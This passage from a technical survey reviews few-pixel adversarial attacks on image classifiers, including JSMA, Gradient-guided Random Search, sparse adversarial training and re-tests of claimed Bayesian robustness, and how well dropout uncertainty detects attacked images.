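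In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the predictions tend to be reversed. The first column compares the sizes of the changes, and the other two compare rankings.

| Networks | Adding: size | Adding: ranking | Removing: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine from RobustBench | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
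| CIFAR-10, two trained against sPGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, four trained against L-infinity attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |

Derivatives were therefore weak guides to which pixels to add, even on the networks where they worked best. The pixels at the top of the ranking matter most to a greedy attack. On one L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, the top 0.1% of pixels had a predicted effect of −0.461 on the margin and a true effect of −0.072, so changing them helped the attacker only about a sixth as much as predicted. On two of the ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% had predicted effects of −0.074 and −0.079 but true effects of +0.020 and +0.053, so changing one of those pixels made the attack harder on average.

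The attack had already failed on all of these images for almost 1,000 steps, so they were harder than average. JSMA starts from a clean image, where its first predictions may be better. This study did not measure derivatives on MNIST.

On ImageNet, derivatives were much better at ranking which altered pixels to remove from the attack than which pixels to add. The advantage wasn't general, since four of the nine RobustBench networks had a lower correlation for removing than for adding. Lemma 1 doesn't explain the difference, because removing a pixel can change the image as much as adding one. The removal score is the derivative times the current change, and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack uses the same score to choose which pixel to freeze. Its advantage over JSMA may come partly from using derivatives to remove pixels, which is the easier task.

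JSMA assumes that the effects of two pixels add up. When the experiment added one pixel and removed another, the true combined effect had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the two true effects. If two additions combine in the same way, the error in JSMA's pair score comes mainly from predicting each pixel's effect rather than from summing the predictions.

The sign of a derivative was somewhat more useful than its size. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. Following the signs found it 26% to 36% of the time on the RobustBench CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% on ImageNet. On the two networks trained against sPGD, following the signs did no better than chance.

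### Gradient-guided Random Search

The attack built on these measurements, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), starts with k random pixels in random colours and repeats four steps:

1. Use the derivatives to score every unchanged pixel by how much it should lower the margin, and every changed pixel by how much it is contributing now.
2. Draw some pixels to add, loosely favouring high scores, and the same number to remove, more strictly favouring low contributions.
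3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of its derivatives indicate.
4. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen. Otherwise undo it, and avoid proposing those pixels again until some swap succeeds.

A temperature T controls how strictly the search follows a ranking. A pixel whose score is z standard deviations above the average gets a weight of exp(z/T). At z = 4, the pixel is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one if T = 4, and 55 times as likely if T = 1. GRS uses a temperature of 4 for adding pixels and 1 for removing them.

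The trials that led to these settings include the closest thing to a test of JSMA's rule of taking the top-ranked pixels. With 50 pixels on two L-infinity-trained ImageNet networks, GRS left robust accuracies of 7.4% and 7.8%. Lowering the temperature for adding pixels to 1, which makes the choice follow the ranking more closely, raised them to 13.0% and 11.0%. Choosing the added pixels at random gave 8.8% and 8.0%, so the attack worked better when it ignored the ranking than when it followed it closely. Even at temperature 1, GRS could undo bad choices, which JSMA cannot do.

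The main comparison used 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy for eight of them, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The sPGD column shows the better of its two versions.

| Network and budget | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 61.1% |
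| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained, 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sPGD-trained (sAT), 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, sPGD-trained (sTRADES), 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50, 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 42.2% |
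| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, 50 | 10.6% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 31.5% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained XCiT, 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 58.6% |

GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack on eight of the 18 settings, significantly weaker on one (the L2-trained network in the table), and not significantly different on the other nine. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 70,000.

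The acceptance rule made the largest difference. When GRS accepted every proposal, as JSMA and sPGD do, robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on the five CIFAR-10 settings tested and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet.

Budget rules partly explain the weak results for σ-zero and GreedyPixel. σ-zero has no fixed budget, so its result counted only if it changed few enough pixels. The GreedyPixel runs could change only the pixels that ranked highest in the clean image and couldn't replace a poor choice. They therefore tested a saliency map computed once, not JSMA, which updates its map.

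The results for networks trained against sPGD remain puzzling. On sTRADES, the derivatives' rankings were worse than chance and their signs were no better than chance, yet GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points. The paper does not explain why removing the derivatives' influence on the proposals weakened the search there.

Even the best figures in the table probably overstate robustness. GRS and sparse-AutoAttack together reduced the robust accuracy of sTRADES to 56.3%, but a longer run of an earlier version of GRS reduced it to 55.3%.

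### Training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. It generates these images for every batch, so the attack must work in few steps. Sparse-RS is too weak after 20 queries to be useful, but 20 steps of sPGD are enough. Zhong and Liu trained networks with sAT, which uses only the attacked images, and with sTRADES, whose loss balances accuracy on clean images against consistent predictions under attack.

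They tested these and other CIFAR-10 networks with sparse-AutoAttack, which could change up to 20 pixels per image. Some of the others had been trained against L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks (four networks) | 84.6% to 92.4% | 5.3% to 6.7% |
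| Against L2 attacks (four) | 89.8% to 95.2% | 4.9% to 14.1% |
| Against L1 attacks (two) | 80.7% and 76.2% | 16.9% and 16.8% |
| Against PGD₀ (two) | 77.5% and 90.0% | 2.4% and 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Training against dense attacks gave little protection from few-pixel ones, and training against PGD₀, a weak few-pixel attack, was no better. One network trained against PGD₀ had a robust accuracy of 61.1% under that attack but 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

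The same approach worked on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 61.2% against attacks that changed 200 pixels. On traffic signs, it raised robust accuracy from 0.3% to 85.4% against attacks that changed 600 pixels. Both tests used 500 images of 224 × 224 pixels.

The protection depends on how the attacked pixels are arranged. sTRADES had a robust accuracy of only 26.7% when the attacker could change one 5 × 5 block of a CIFAR-10 image, even though 25 pixels is only five more than the usual limit. Training on such blocks raised robust accuracy to 55.9%. None of these networks estimates its uncertainty.

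Training with a single-step attack takes much less compute, but Zhong, Huang and Liu found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) that it gives much weaker protection. Under sparse-AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

Zhong and colleagues traced the failure to the choice of pixels. An sAT network trained with one-step attacks on 20 pixels classified 77.5% of clean images correctly but 90.4% of images under the one-step attack, apparently because it had learned to use the attack's changes as clues. In dense training, a similar failure arises when the network withstands changes of one size but not smaller ones. To test for this, they scaled the one-step changes down in stages, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The stronger attacks succeeded by changing different pixels.

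Training is also difficult because, according to their mathematical analysis, a tiny change in the network's weights can move the most damaging perturbation to entirely different pixels, making the slope of the training loss jump abruptly. The possible jump grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations, which can be much larger under an L0 budget than under the usual dense limits. Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss with softer labels and a balanced loss like that of sTRADES, and report that this narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

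### Sparse saliency maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training also changes the derivatives that saliency maps display. Maps from ordinary networks look noisy, while those from networks trained against L-infinity attacks have large values on few pixels and small ones elsewhere. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

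An L-infinity attacker who can shift every pixel by up to a small ε can change an output f by at most about ε × ‖∇f‖₁, where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Training against such attacks therefore acts like a penalty on that sum. This penalty favours sparse gradients because it shrinks small derivatives as strongly as large ones and can drive the small ones to zero. The corresponding penalty for L2 attacks is the gradient's Euclidean length, which doesn't favour concentrating the gradient on a few pixels.

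Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow while the attack size and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among such classifiers, minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f

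where complexity measures how large the weights must be to represent f, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For a linear classifier with weights w, this is the sum of their absolute values plus α times their ordinary length.

The theorem covers a close variant of standard adversarial training and doesn't extend to deep networks, but experiments on deep networks showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, networks trained against larger L-infinity shifts had sparser derivatives. Training against small shifts increased sparsity while leaving accuracy on clean images about the same. Neither training against L2 attacks nor a stronger penalty on large weights increased sparsity on the measure Lunk and colleagues used to compare them.

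A sparse map could make a few-pixel attack easier, by showing which pixels matter, or harder, because the derivatives are smaller overall. Lunk and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD, a dense attack, so their results don't favour either possibility. The few-pixel benchmarks include many networks trained against L-infinity attacks but don't relate their robustness to the sparsity of their maps. In the GRS measurements, the scores for adding a pixel were far more concentrated on a few extreme values on three such ImageNet networks than on an ordinary network. The experiment checked the top-ranked pixels on two of the three, and changing those pixels raised the margin on average.

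## The theory that Bayesian networks resist attack, and its re-tests

From 2018 on, several researchers argued that Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial examples without any special training. One argument is that a good enough Bayesian network is uncertain about every image unlike its training data, so it cannot give a confident wrong answer for an altered image. Another is that averaging over many networks cancels the derivatives that attacks follow. The second argument is directly relevant to JSMA, which uses derivatives to choose every pixel it changes. In 2024, Feng and colleagues found coding errors in the main supporting experiments, though they did not dispute the theory that the derivatives cancel.

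### Two conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, count an image as adversarial only if the network is confident about it, meaning that it gives a class a probability above 1 − ε (0.9 when ε is 0.1). The image may be a changed version of one that the network confidently put in another class, or a meaningless picture far from the training data.

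This definition leaves out many JSMA images, because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, often before the network is confident in the new label. Wiyatno and Xu measured average softmax entropies on an ordinary MNIST network that, if they are in nats, are well above the 0.325 of a two-class prediction at 0.9 confidence. The theorem does not rule out such unconfident mistakes, but a classifier with an uncertainty threshold could decline to label these images.

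Gal and Smith prove their result for two classes, under two conditions:

1. The network gives the correct class a probability of 1 on every training image, and on every version of it produced by a transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as shifting a digit sideways.
2. Around each of these images is a small ball in which the prediction stays confident. Everywhere outside the balls, epistemic uncertainty exceeds H(ε), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε.

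The balls exist because the output changes continuously with the image. The network correctly labels any image inside a ball. For an image outside all the balls, epistemic uncertainty exceeds H(ε), and so does total entropy, which is at least as large. With two classes, both class probabilities therefore lie between ε and 1 − ε, so the network is not confident in either class.

The proof does not depend on how the attacker alters the image, so it would cover JSMA as well as PGD. Without the first condition, a network could avoid adversarial examples by being uncertain about everything except its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate this with points on two concentric spheres, one for each class. If rotation is built into the network, one training point per sphere is enough. A Bayesian network without built-in rotation would have no adversarial examples on the spheres but would reject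 nearly all valid points. The conditions are hard to meet. For photographs, Gal and Smith concede that it is very difficult to say which transformations to build in. They also stress that they have not proved that any network meets both conditions.

They tested the idea on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The attack was the momentum iterative method (MIM), a dense attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

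| Largest change per pixel | Bayesian: MIM | Bayesian: random noise | Ordinary: MIM | Ordinary: random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

Each percentage is the share of images whose label changed. MIM changed only slightly more of the Bayesian network's labels than noise did, but the attack was probably weakened because each gradient came from a single newly sampled network, while the prediction it had to change was an average over many networks.

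### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

Gal and Smith also compared Monte Carlo dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on real MNIST digits. They compressed each digit to two numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. They then laid a grid over the resulting plane, turned each grid point back into an image and measured the epistemic uncertainty there. Dropout had "holes", regions far from any digit where the rebuilt images were nonsense but the epistemic uncertainty was close to zero. These holes violate the second condition. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had no such holes.

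The same two researchers reported these holes in another paper that year, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018). They suggest that dropout captures only one cluster of similar networks instead of the full range that fits the data. An ensemble of separately trained dropout networks should cover more of that range, and it filled some of the holes. Gal and Smith found that an ensemble of four reduced MIM's success on MNIST from 37% to 26% with changes of up to 0.1, and from 91% to 79% with changes of up to 0.175.

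The grid contains only images that the autoencoder can produce. A JSMA image, a digit with a few white specks, is probably not among them, so the map of holes does not show how uncertain a dropout network would be about it.

### Why derivatives might cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, start from the geometry of images. Real digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible 784-pixel images, and one can picture them as a thin sheet within it, called the data manifold. The argument has three steps:

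1. With unlimited data and a wide enough network, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the sheet. Moving along the sheet then leaves the loss unchanged, so only directions off the sheet can help an attacker.
2. The data don't determine what the network does off the sheet. For any network whose output rises in some direction off the sheet, another fits the data equally well and falls at the same rate.
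3. If the prior doesn't favour either network, both get the same weight in the Bayesian average and their slopes cancel.

The first step proves more than necessary. A smooth loss that cannot be negative is flat wherever it reaches zero, so each individual network already has a zero loss gradient when its loss is exactly zero. Cancellation matters for the outputs, which can change steeply off the sheet even when the loss is zero. The third step has a gap, because the existence of an opposite network doesn't guarantee that the two kinds are equally common.

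*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) calls the earlier cancellation result a conjecture and proves a version of it for outputs. The proof uses the fact that a Bayesian network with independent normal priors approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows to infinity. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its average prediction for an image x is a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training images. For standard fully connected networks, the similarity between x and x′ depends only on the dot products x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′.

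Suppose images have two pixels and all real ones have equal values in both, such as (a, a), so they lie on a line. A step off this line moves (t, t) to (t + s, t − s). The dot product with a training image stays at 2at, and x·x becomes 2t² + 2s², whose slope in s is 4s. That slope is zero on the line, where s = 0, so the similarities, and therefore the average prediction, don't change at first. Off the line the slope isn't zero, so the guarantee no longer applies.

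The cancellation occurs in a network of any width for a pixel that is black in every training image. The pixel's value is always zero in training, so the data provide no information about the weights attached to it. In an ordinary network, these weights keep traces of their random starting values, which can give the output a large derivative with respect to the pixel. In an exact Bayesian network, the weights keep their prior distribution, which is symmetric around zero, so the average derivative is exactly zero as long as the pixel stays black.

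The general theorem requires an infinitely wide network, the exact posterior distribution and data that lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect it to hold approximately on curved surfaces. They point out that only the average slope across networks is zero, and individual networks can still have steep slopes. In a test with data on a line, networks with 512 hidden units had an average slope off the line of 0.013 to 0.048 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, depending on the assumed noise, and 0.123 with ordinary training.

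### What averaging does to a saliency map

A Bayesian classifier's prediction is the average of S networks' probabilities:

p̄(x) = (1/S) Σₛ p(x, wₛ)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∂p̄_t/∂xᵢ = (1/S) Σₛ ∂p_t(x, wₛ)/∂xᵢ

The Jacobian of the average is therefore the average of the Jacobians, and JSMA can use it like any other Jacobian. Since these are derivatives of probabilities, the score for each pixel or pair is again α². The attacker needs only the target class's row, which takes one backward pass per network. With 100 networks and 56 rounds, the attack takes 5,600 backward passes.

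The logit version has no such natural form, because averaging logits produces a different classifier from averaging probabilities. Suppose two networks each have two classes, and the target's logit is 10 higher than the other class's in one network and 2 lower in the other. Averaging the logits gives the target a lead of 4 and a probability of 0.98, but averaging the two probabilities gives only 0.56. An attack on the averaged logits could therefore stop well before the real classifier, which averages probabilities, changes its label.

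Averaging also makes the map noisy. If a pixel's derivative has a standard deviation of 1 across networks, its average has a standard error of 0.32 over ten networks and 0.1 over 100. JSMA picks the largest of many such averages, so it tends to choose pixels whose averages are too high by chance. Among 784 pixels with no real effect and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest average would be around 1.0 with ten networks and 0.32 with 100. PGD can recover from a noisy step, but JSMA never undoes a change. An attacker could instead draw a fixed set of networks, attack their exact average, and check the result on fresh draws.

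If the theorem's conditions held, the slopes off the sheet would be zero in the first saliency map. In the Gaussian-process limit, those slopes are statistically independent of the outputs on the sheet, so they also average to zero after the softmax. But JSMA turns pixels fully white, and a zero slope is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change. Suppose two networks both give the target a logit of −2 relative to the only other class, and brightening a pixel from 0 to 1 raises this logit by 8 in one network and lowers it by 8 in the other. The target's average probability then rises from about 0.12 to about 0.50.

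| Pixel value | Target probability, network A | Network B | Average | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The average slope at the start is exactly zero, so JSMA would give the pixel no score. But brightening the pixel brings the classifier to the boundary of a different label. A search that tries whole changes, such as Sparse-RS, could find this change. After the change, the networks disagree almost as much as is possible with two classes, so a threshold on epistemic uncertainty could catch it.

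The pixels JSMA chooses need not cause as much disagreement between the networks. Suppose one pixel has a target derivative of +2 in both networks, while another has +6 in one and −2 in the other. Both average +2, so the saliency map does not distinguish them. Changing the first pixel moves both networks towards the target, and their disagreement may stay small.

Attacks that use the loss need more care, because the gradient of the average prediction's loss differs from the average of the networks' loss gradients:

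∇(−log p̄_y) = −Σₛ ∇p_y(x, wₛ) / Σₛ p_y(x, wₛ)

average of ∇(−log p_y) = −(1/S) Σₛ ∇p_y(x, wₛ) / p_y(x, wₛ)

The second expression divides by each network's own probability, which gives a large weight to networks that are already wrong. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, so the average prediction is still correct at 0.55. Brightening a pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 in the first network and raises it at a rate of 1 in the second. The average loss gradient is −0.25, so an attacker who follows it would darken the pixel. But the gradient of the average prediction's loss is +0.10, so brightening is the right choice.

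### The coding errors behind the reported robustness

Carbone and colleagues attacked their networks on 500 images, with 250 sampled networks and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network for MNIST had a robust accuracy of 96.0% under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD, but 85.0% under random changes of the same size. They took this as evidence that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. But the lower accuracy under random changes also means that many adversarial examples existed within the limit and that PGD failed to find them.

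Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three problems:

- The attacks averaged the networks' loss gradients instead of using the loss of the average prediction.
- The code applied the softmax function twice. A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, which distorts the loss that the attack follows.
- The logits were so large that rounding produced gradients of exactly zero for many images. JSMA-F's saliency map went blank on distilled networks for the same reason.

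To correct this, they removed the extra softmax, used the loss of the average prediction and divided the logits by 100 while crafting the images. They then tested those images on the original network.

| MNIST network | Clean, re-test | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-test | PGD, reported | PGD, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

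The fall from 97.0% to 2.19% overstates the effect of the corrections, because the re-test allowed changes of up to 0.3, while the original limit was 0.1. Feng and colleagues give no corrected figure for these networks at 0.1, but they tested their own networks at a range of limits below 0.3, and the Bayesian ones also had no marked advantage over ordinary ones at those limits.

Bortolussi and colleagues' 2022 paper had already reported less robustness in a different network, which had one hidden layer. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.1, that network's accuracy was 86.4% when trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% with ordinary training. The paper also found Bayesian networks harder to fool with ZOO, an attack that estimates derivatives by querying the network with slightly altered images. Feng and colleagues traced the 2022 results to the same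 faulty code but re-ran only FGSM and PGD. ZOO does not use backpropagation, but it can also fail when outputs are so saturated that small changes to the image have no measurable effect on them.

Feng and colleagues found related mistakes in how Zhang and colleagues evaluated their 2021 training method. Zhang and colleagues had attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average of the networks, and had used a PGD step size of 10,000 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. With corrected attacks and pixel changes of up to 0.16, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 11.38% to 4.22%.

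They then trained new networks and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD, drawing ten networks at each step. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255, all with ResNet-18. Function-space variational inference is a newer method that fits a distribution over the functions a network computes.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
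| Variational inference over weights | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

Under FGSM, the best Bayesian network looks almost twice as robust as the ordinary one. Under PGD the difference disappears, so a study that used only FGSM could easily have reported a Bayesian advantage. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was too slow for these networks, but on a small MNIST network with about 100,000 weights, its robust accuracy under PGD was 0.57%, compared with 1.10% for ordinary training.

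These results refute the reported robustness of practical networks but not the limit theorem, because none of the tested networks was infinitely wide or had an exact posterior. All the attacks could change every pixel, within an L-infinity limit. The success of PGD shows that averaging leaves usable gradients in practice, which suggests that JSMA would find some too. The tests do not show how many pixels JSMA would need to change.

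### Can epistemic uncertainty reveal an attack?

A network that gives the wrong label may still be uncertain about it. Smith and Gal argue that epistemic uncertainty should detect attacks better than total entropy, which is also high for clean but ambiguous images. In 2018, they tested this with Monte Carlo dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, using 20 passes per image. The task was to separate attacked photographs from clean and noisy ones.

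| Attack, up to 5 brightness levels | ROC-AUC, epistemic | ROC-AUC, total entropy | Labels changed, dropout on | Labels changed, dropout off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.728 | 0.071 | 90.0% | 75.7% |
| MIM | 0.657 | 0.048 | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Fast gradient method (single step) | 0.557 | 0.426 | 56.3% | 51.7% |

An ROC-AUC of 0.071 means that attacked photographs almost always had lower entropy than the others. Their epistemic uncertainty, however, tended to be higher. Smith and Gal did not consider dropout a convincing defence, but they concluded that it made networks harder to attack. Their own attack success rates are evidence against that conclusion. They also noted a weakness in the detector. Epistemic uncertainty can never exceed total entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident enough must lower both.

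The detection result did not hold up in the re-test. Feng and colleagues found that the code limited the noisy photographs' pixel values to between 0 and 1, when the real range was 0 to 255. This erased most of each picture and made the noisy photographs look alike, with very low epistemic uncertainty, so the attacked photographs seemed uncertain by comparison. The network also normalised its internal values separately for each batch. Because clean, noisy and attacked photographs came in separate batches, this could have revealed which kind each batch contained. The code applied the softmax twice here as well.

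With these errors corrected, rejecting the most uncertain photographs did not raise accuracy on the rest, even against the original ten-step attack. Epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues reported accuracy at each rejection rate instead of ROC-AUC, so their results can't be compared directly with the ROC-AUC of 0.728. They did not re-test a similar experiment by Gal and Smith, in which an ensemble of five dropout networks raised the ROC-AUC under MIM from 0.63 to 0.77.

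### Selective prediction and the two-stage attack

Feng and colleagues also built an attack, PGD+, for classifiers that can decline to answer. It spends 40 steps making the classifier wrong, then another 40 lowering the classifier's total uncertainty, while staying within the same limit around the original image. It uses the network's predicted label, so it doesn't need the true one. They found it stronger than attacks that spend all 80 steps targeting accuracy alone or accuracy and uncertainty together.

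The table shows average selective accuracy. Random rejection scores about 50% on this measure, a perfect ranking about 85% and the worst possible ranking about 15%. The MNIST and FashionMNIST models are small convolutional networks.

| Method | MNIST: PGD | PGD+ | FashionMNIST: PGD | PGD+ | CIFAR-10: PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% | not run | not run |
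| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational inference over weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

For the three methods that needed less computation, using uncertainty to reject images was worse than not using it, because the classifier rejected clean images before attacked ones. Plain PGD was often enough to cause this, because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. JSMA images may be much easier to reject, unless the attacker keeps running JSMA after the label first becomes wrong.

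Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed above 50% on MNIST even under PGD+. Its uncertainty still carried some information about which images had been attacked, as Gal and Smith's theory suggests it should when inference is more accurate. On FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell below 50%. These tests ranked images by total uncertainty because epistemic uncertainty had shown no advantage in the re-test with dropout, so they do not show whether epistemic uncertainty alone would have done better with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

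The FGSM results were again misleading. The four methods scored 75% to 89% against FGSM on MNIST because the attack failed on some images and left the network uncertain about many others.

### Training Bayesian networks to resist attacks

More recent work treats robustness as something to add to a Bayesian network. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found that an undefended variational network's accuracy on MNIST fell from 96% to 6% under 50 steps of PGD with an L2 limit of 2. This was a different kind of dense attack from those in the 2024 re-test, and it also succeeded.

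Arce and colleagues then trained networks on attacked images, treating the attacker's method as uncertain too. They drew the attacks from a mixture with varying settings and added randomness. The resulting network was 97% accurate on clean images and 70% accurate under the same PGD attack, compared with 87% and 14% for a network trained on a mix of clean images and fixed one-step attacks. The undefended network also averaged over weights, so the improvement came from the training.

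A typical JSMA image would also fall outside the L2 limit of 2 within which Arce and colleagues measured robustness. Turning n black pixels white gives an L2 distance of √n, so the limit allows only four such changes. JSMA usually needed several times as many in Wiyatno and Xu's tests on ordinary MNIST networks.

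## Experiments that use uncertainty to detect attacked images

Feng and colleagues' re-tests of Bayesian networks used only dense attacks. Few researchers have run JSMA against a detector that measures uncertainty. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 detection methods and the attacks that each method's inventors tried. The inventors of 12 methods tried JSMA, but only one of those methods measures how much a network's predictions vary. That method dates from 2017, and two other groups have since re-tested it with JSMA images.

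### How dropout variance becomes a detection score

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built the detector on Monte Carlo dropout. They run each image through the network 50 times and calculate

U(x) = average of ‖p‖² − ‖average of p‖²

where p is the list of class probabilities from one pass and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. U equals the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. If half the passes give a digit a 0.9 probability of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 9, and the other half give the reverse, U is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. If every pass gives an even split, U is zero. Like mutual information, the score responds to disagreement among the passes and ignores any ambiguity on which they all agree.

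Feinman and colleagues added a density score, which compares an image with the training images of the class that the network predicts. The comparison uses φ(x), the outputs of the network's last hidden layer:

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), over training images xᵢ of the predicted class

A training image adds nearly 1 to the sum if its hidden-layer outputs are close to those of x, and nearly 0 if they are far away. A low sum means x looks unusual for its predicted class.

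The density and dropout scores should detect different images. An altered image far from every training image of its new class has a low density. An image near the boundary between its old and new classes may have a normal density, but small changes to the network can change its predicted class, so the dropout passes tend to give different predictions. Feinman and colleagues expected altered images to be hardest to detect when they are close to the new class and far from any boundary, because neither score is then very abnormal.

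### JSMA beside the other attacks

They attacked only correctly classified test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number digits cropped from street photographs). One version of BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, and another ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. They used the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the test included two attacks that change only a few pixels.

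In the table, "uncertainty rose" is the share of attacked images whose dropout variance is higher than that of their clean originals. The ROC-AUC is for a logistic regression that combines the dropout and density scores.

| Attack | MNIST: uncertainty rose | MNIST: ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10: ROC-AUC | SVHN: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 98.7% | 0.981 | 93.5% | 0.915 | 0.913 |
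| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 98.5% | 0.979 | 92.9% | 0.922 | 0.928 |
| BIM, stopped at label change | 99.2% | 0.972 | 83.4% | 0.811 | 0.821 |
| BIM, continued | 60.7% | 0.821 | 4.0% | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| FGSM | 92.2% | 0.906 | 74.7% | 0.722 | 0.890 |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks that change only a few pixels raised the dropout variance more consistently than any of the attacks that change many. Feinman and colleagues say that JSMA, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the early-stopping BIM were the easiest for the combined detector to detect on MNIST, but they don't explain why.

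The stopping rule may be part of the reason. The two BIM rows differ only in when the attack stops. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4% of images when BIM stopped at the label change, but for only 4.0% when it continued. JSMA also stops when the label changes, which leaves many of its images near a boundary, where dropout passes disagree. The stopping rule can't explain everything, because JSMA raised the uncertainty of more CIFAR-10 images than early-stopping BIM did. JSMA also changed the images far more, by an average L2 distance of 3.45 compared with 0.48.

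Feinman and colleagues compared each JSMA image with a control made by flipping the same number of pixels at random. The JSMA image had the higher dropout variance in 97.5% of cases on MNIST and 87.4% on CIFAR-10, so random pixel changes alone did not account for the higher variance of attacked images.

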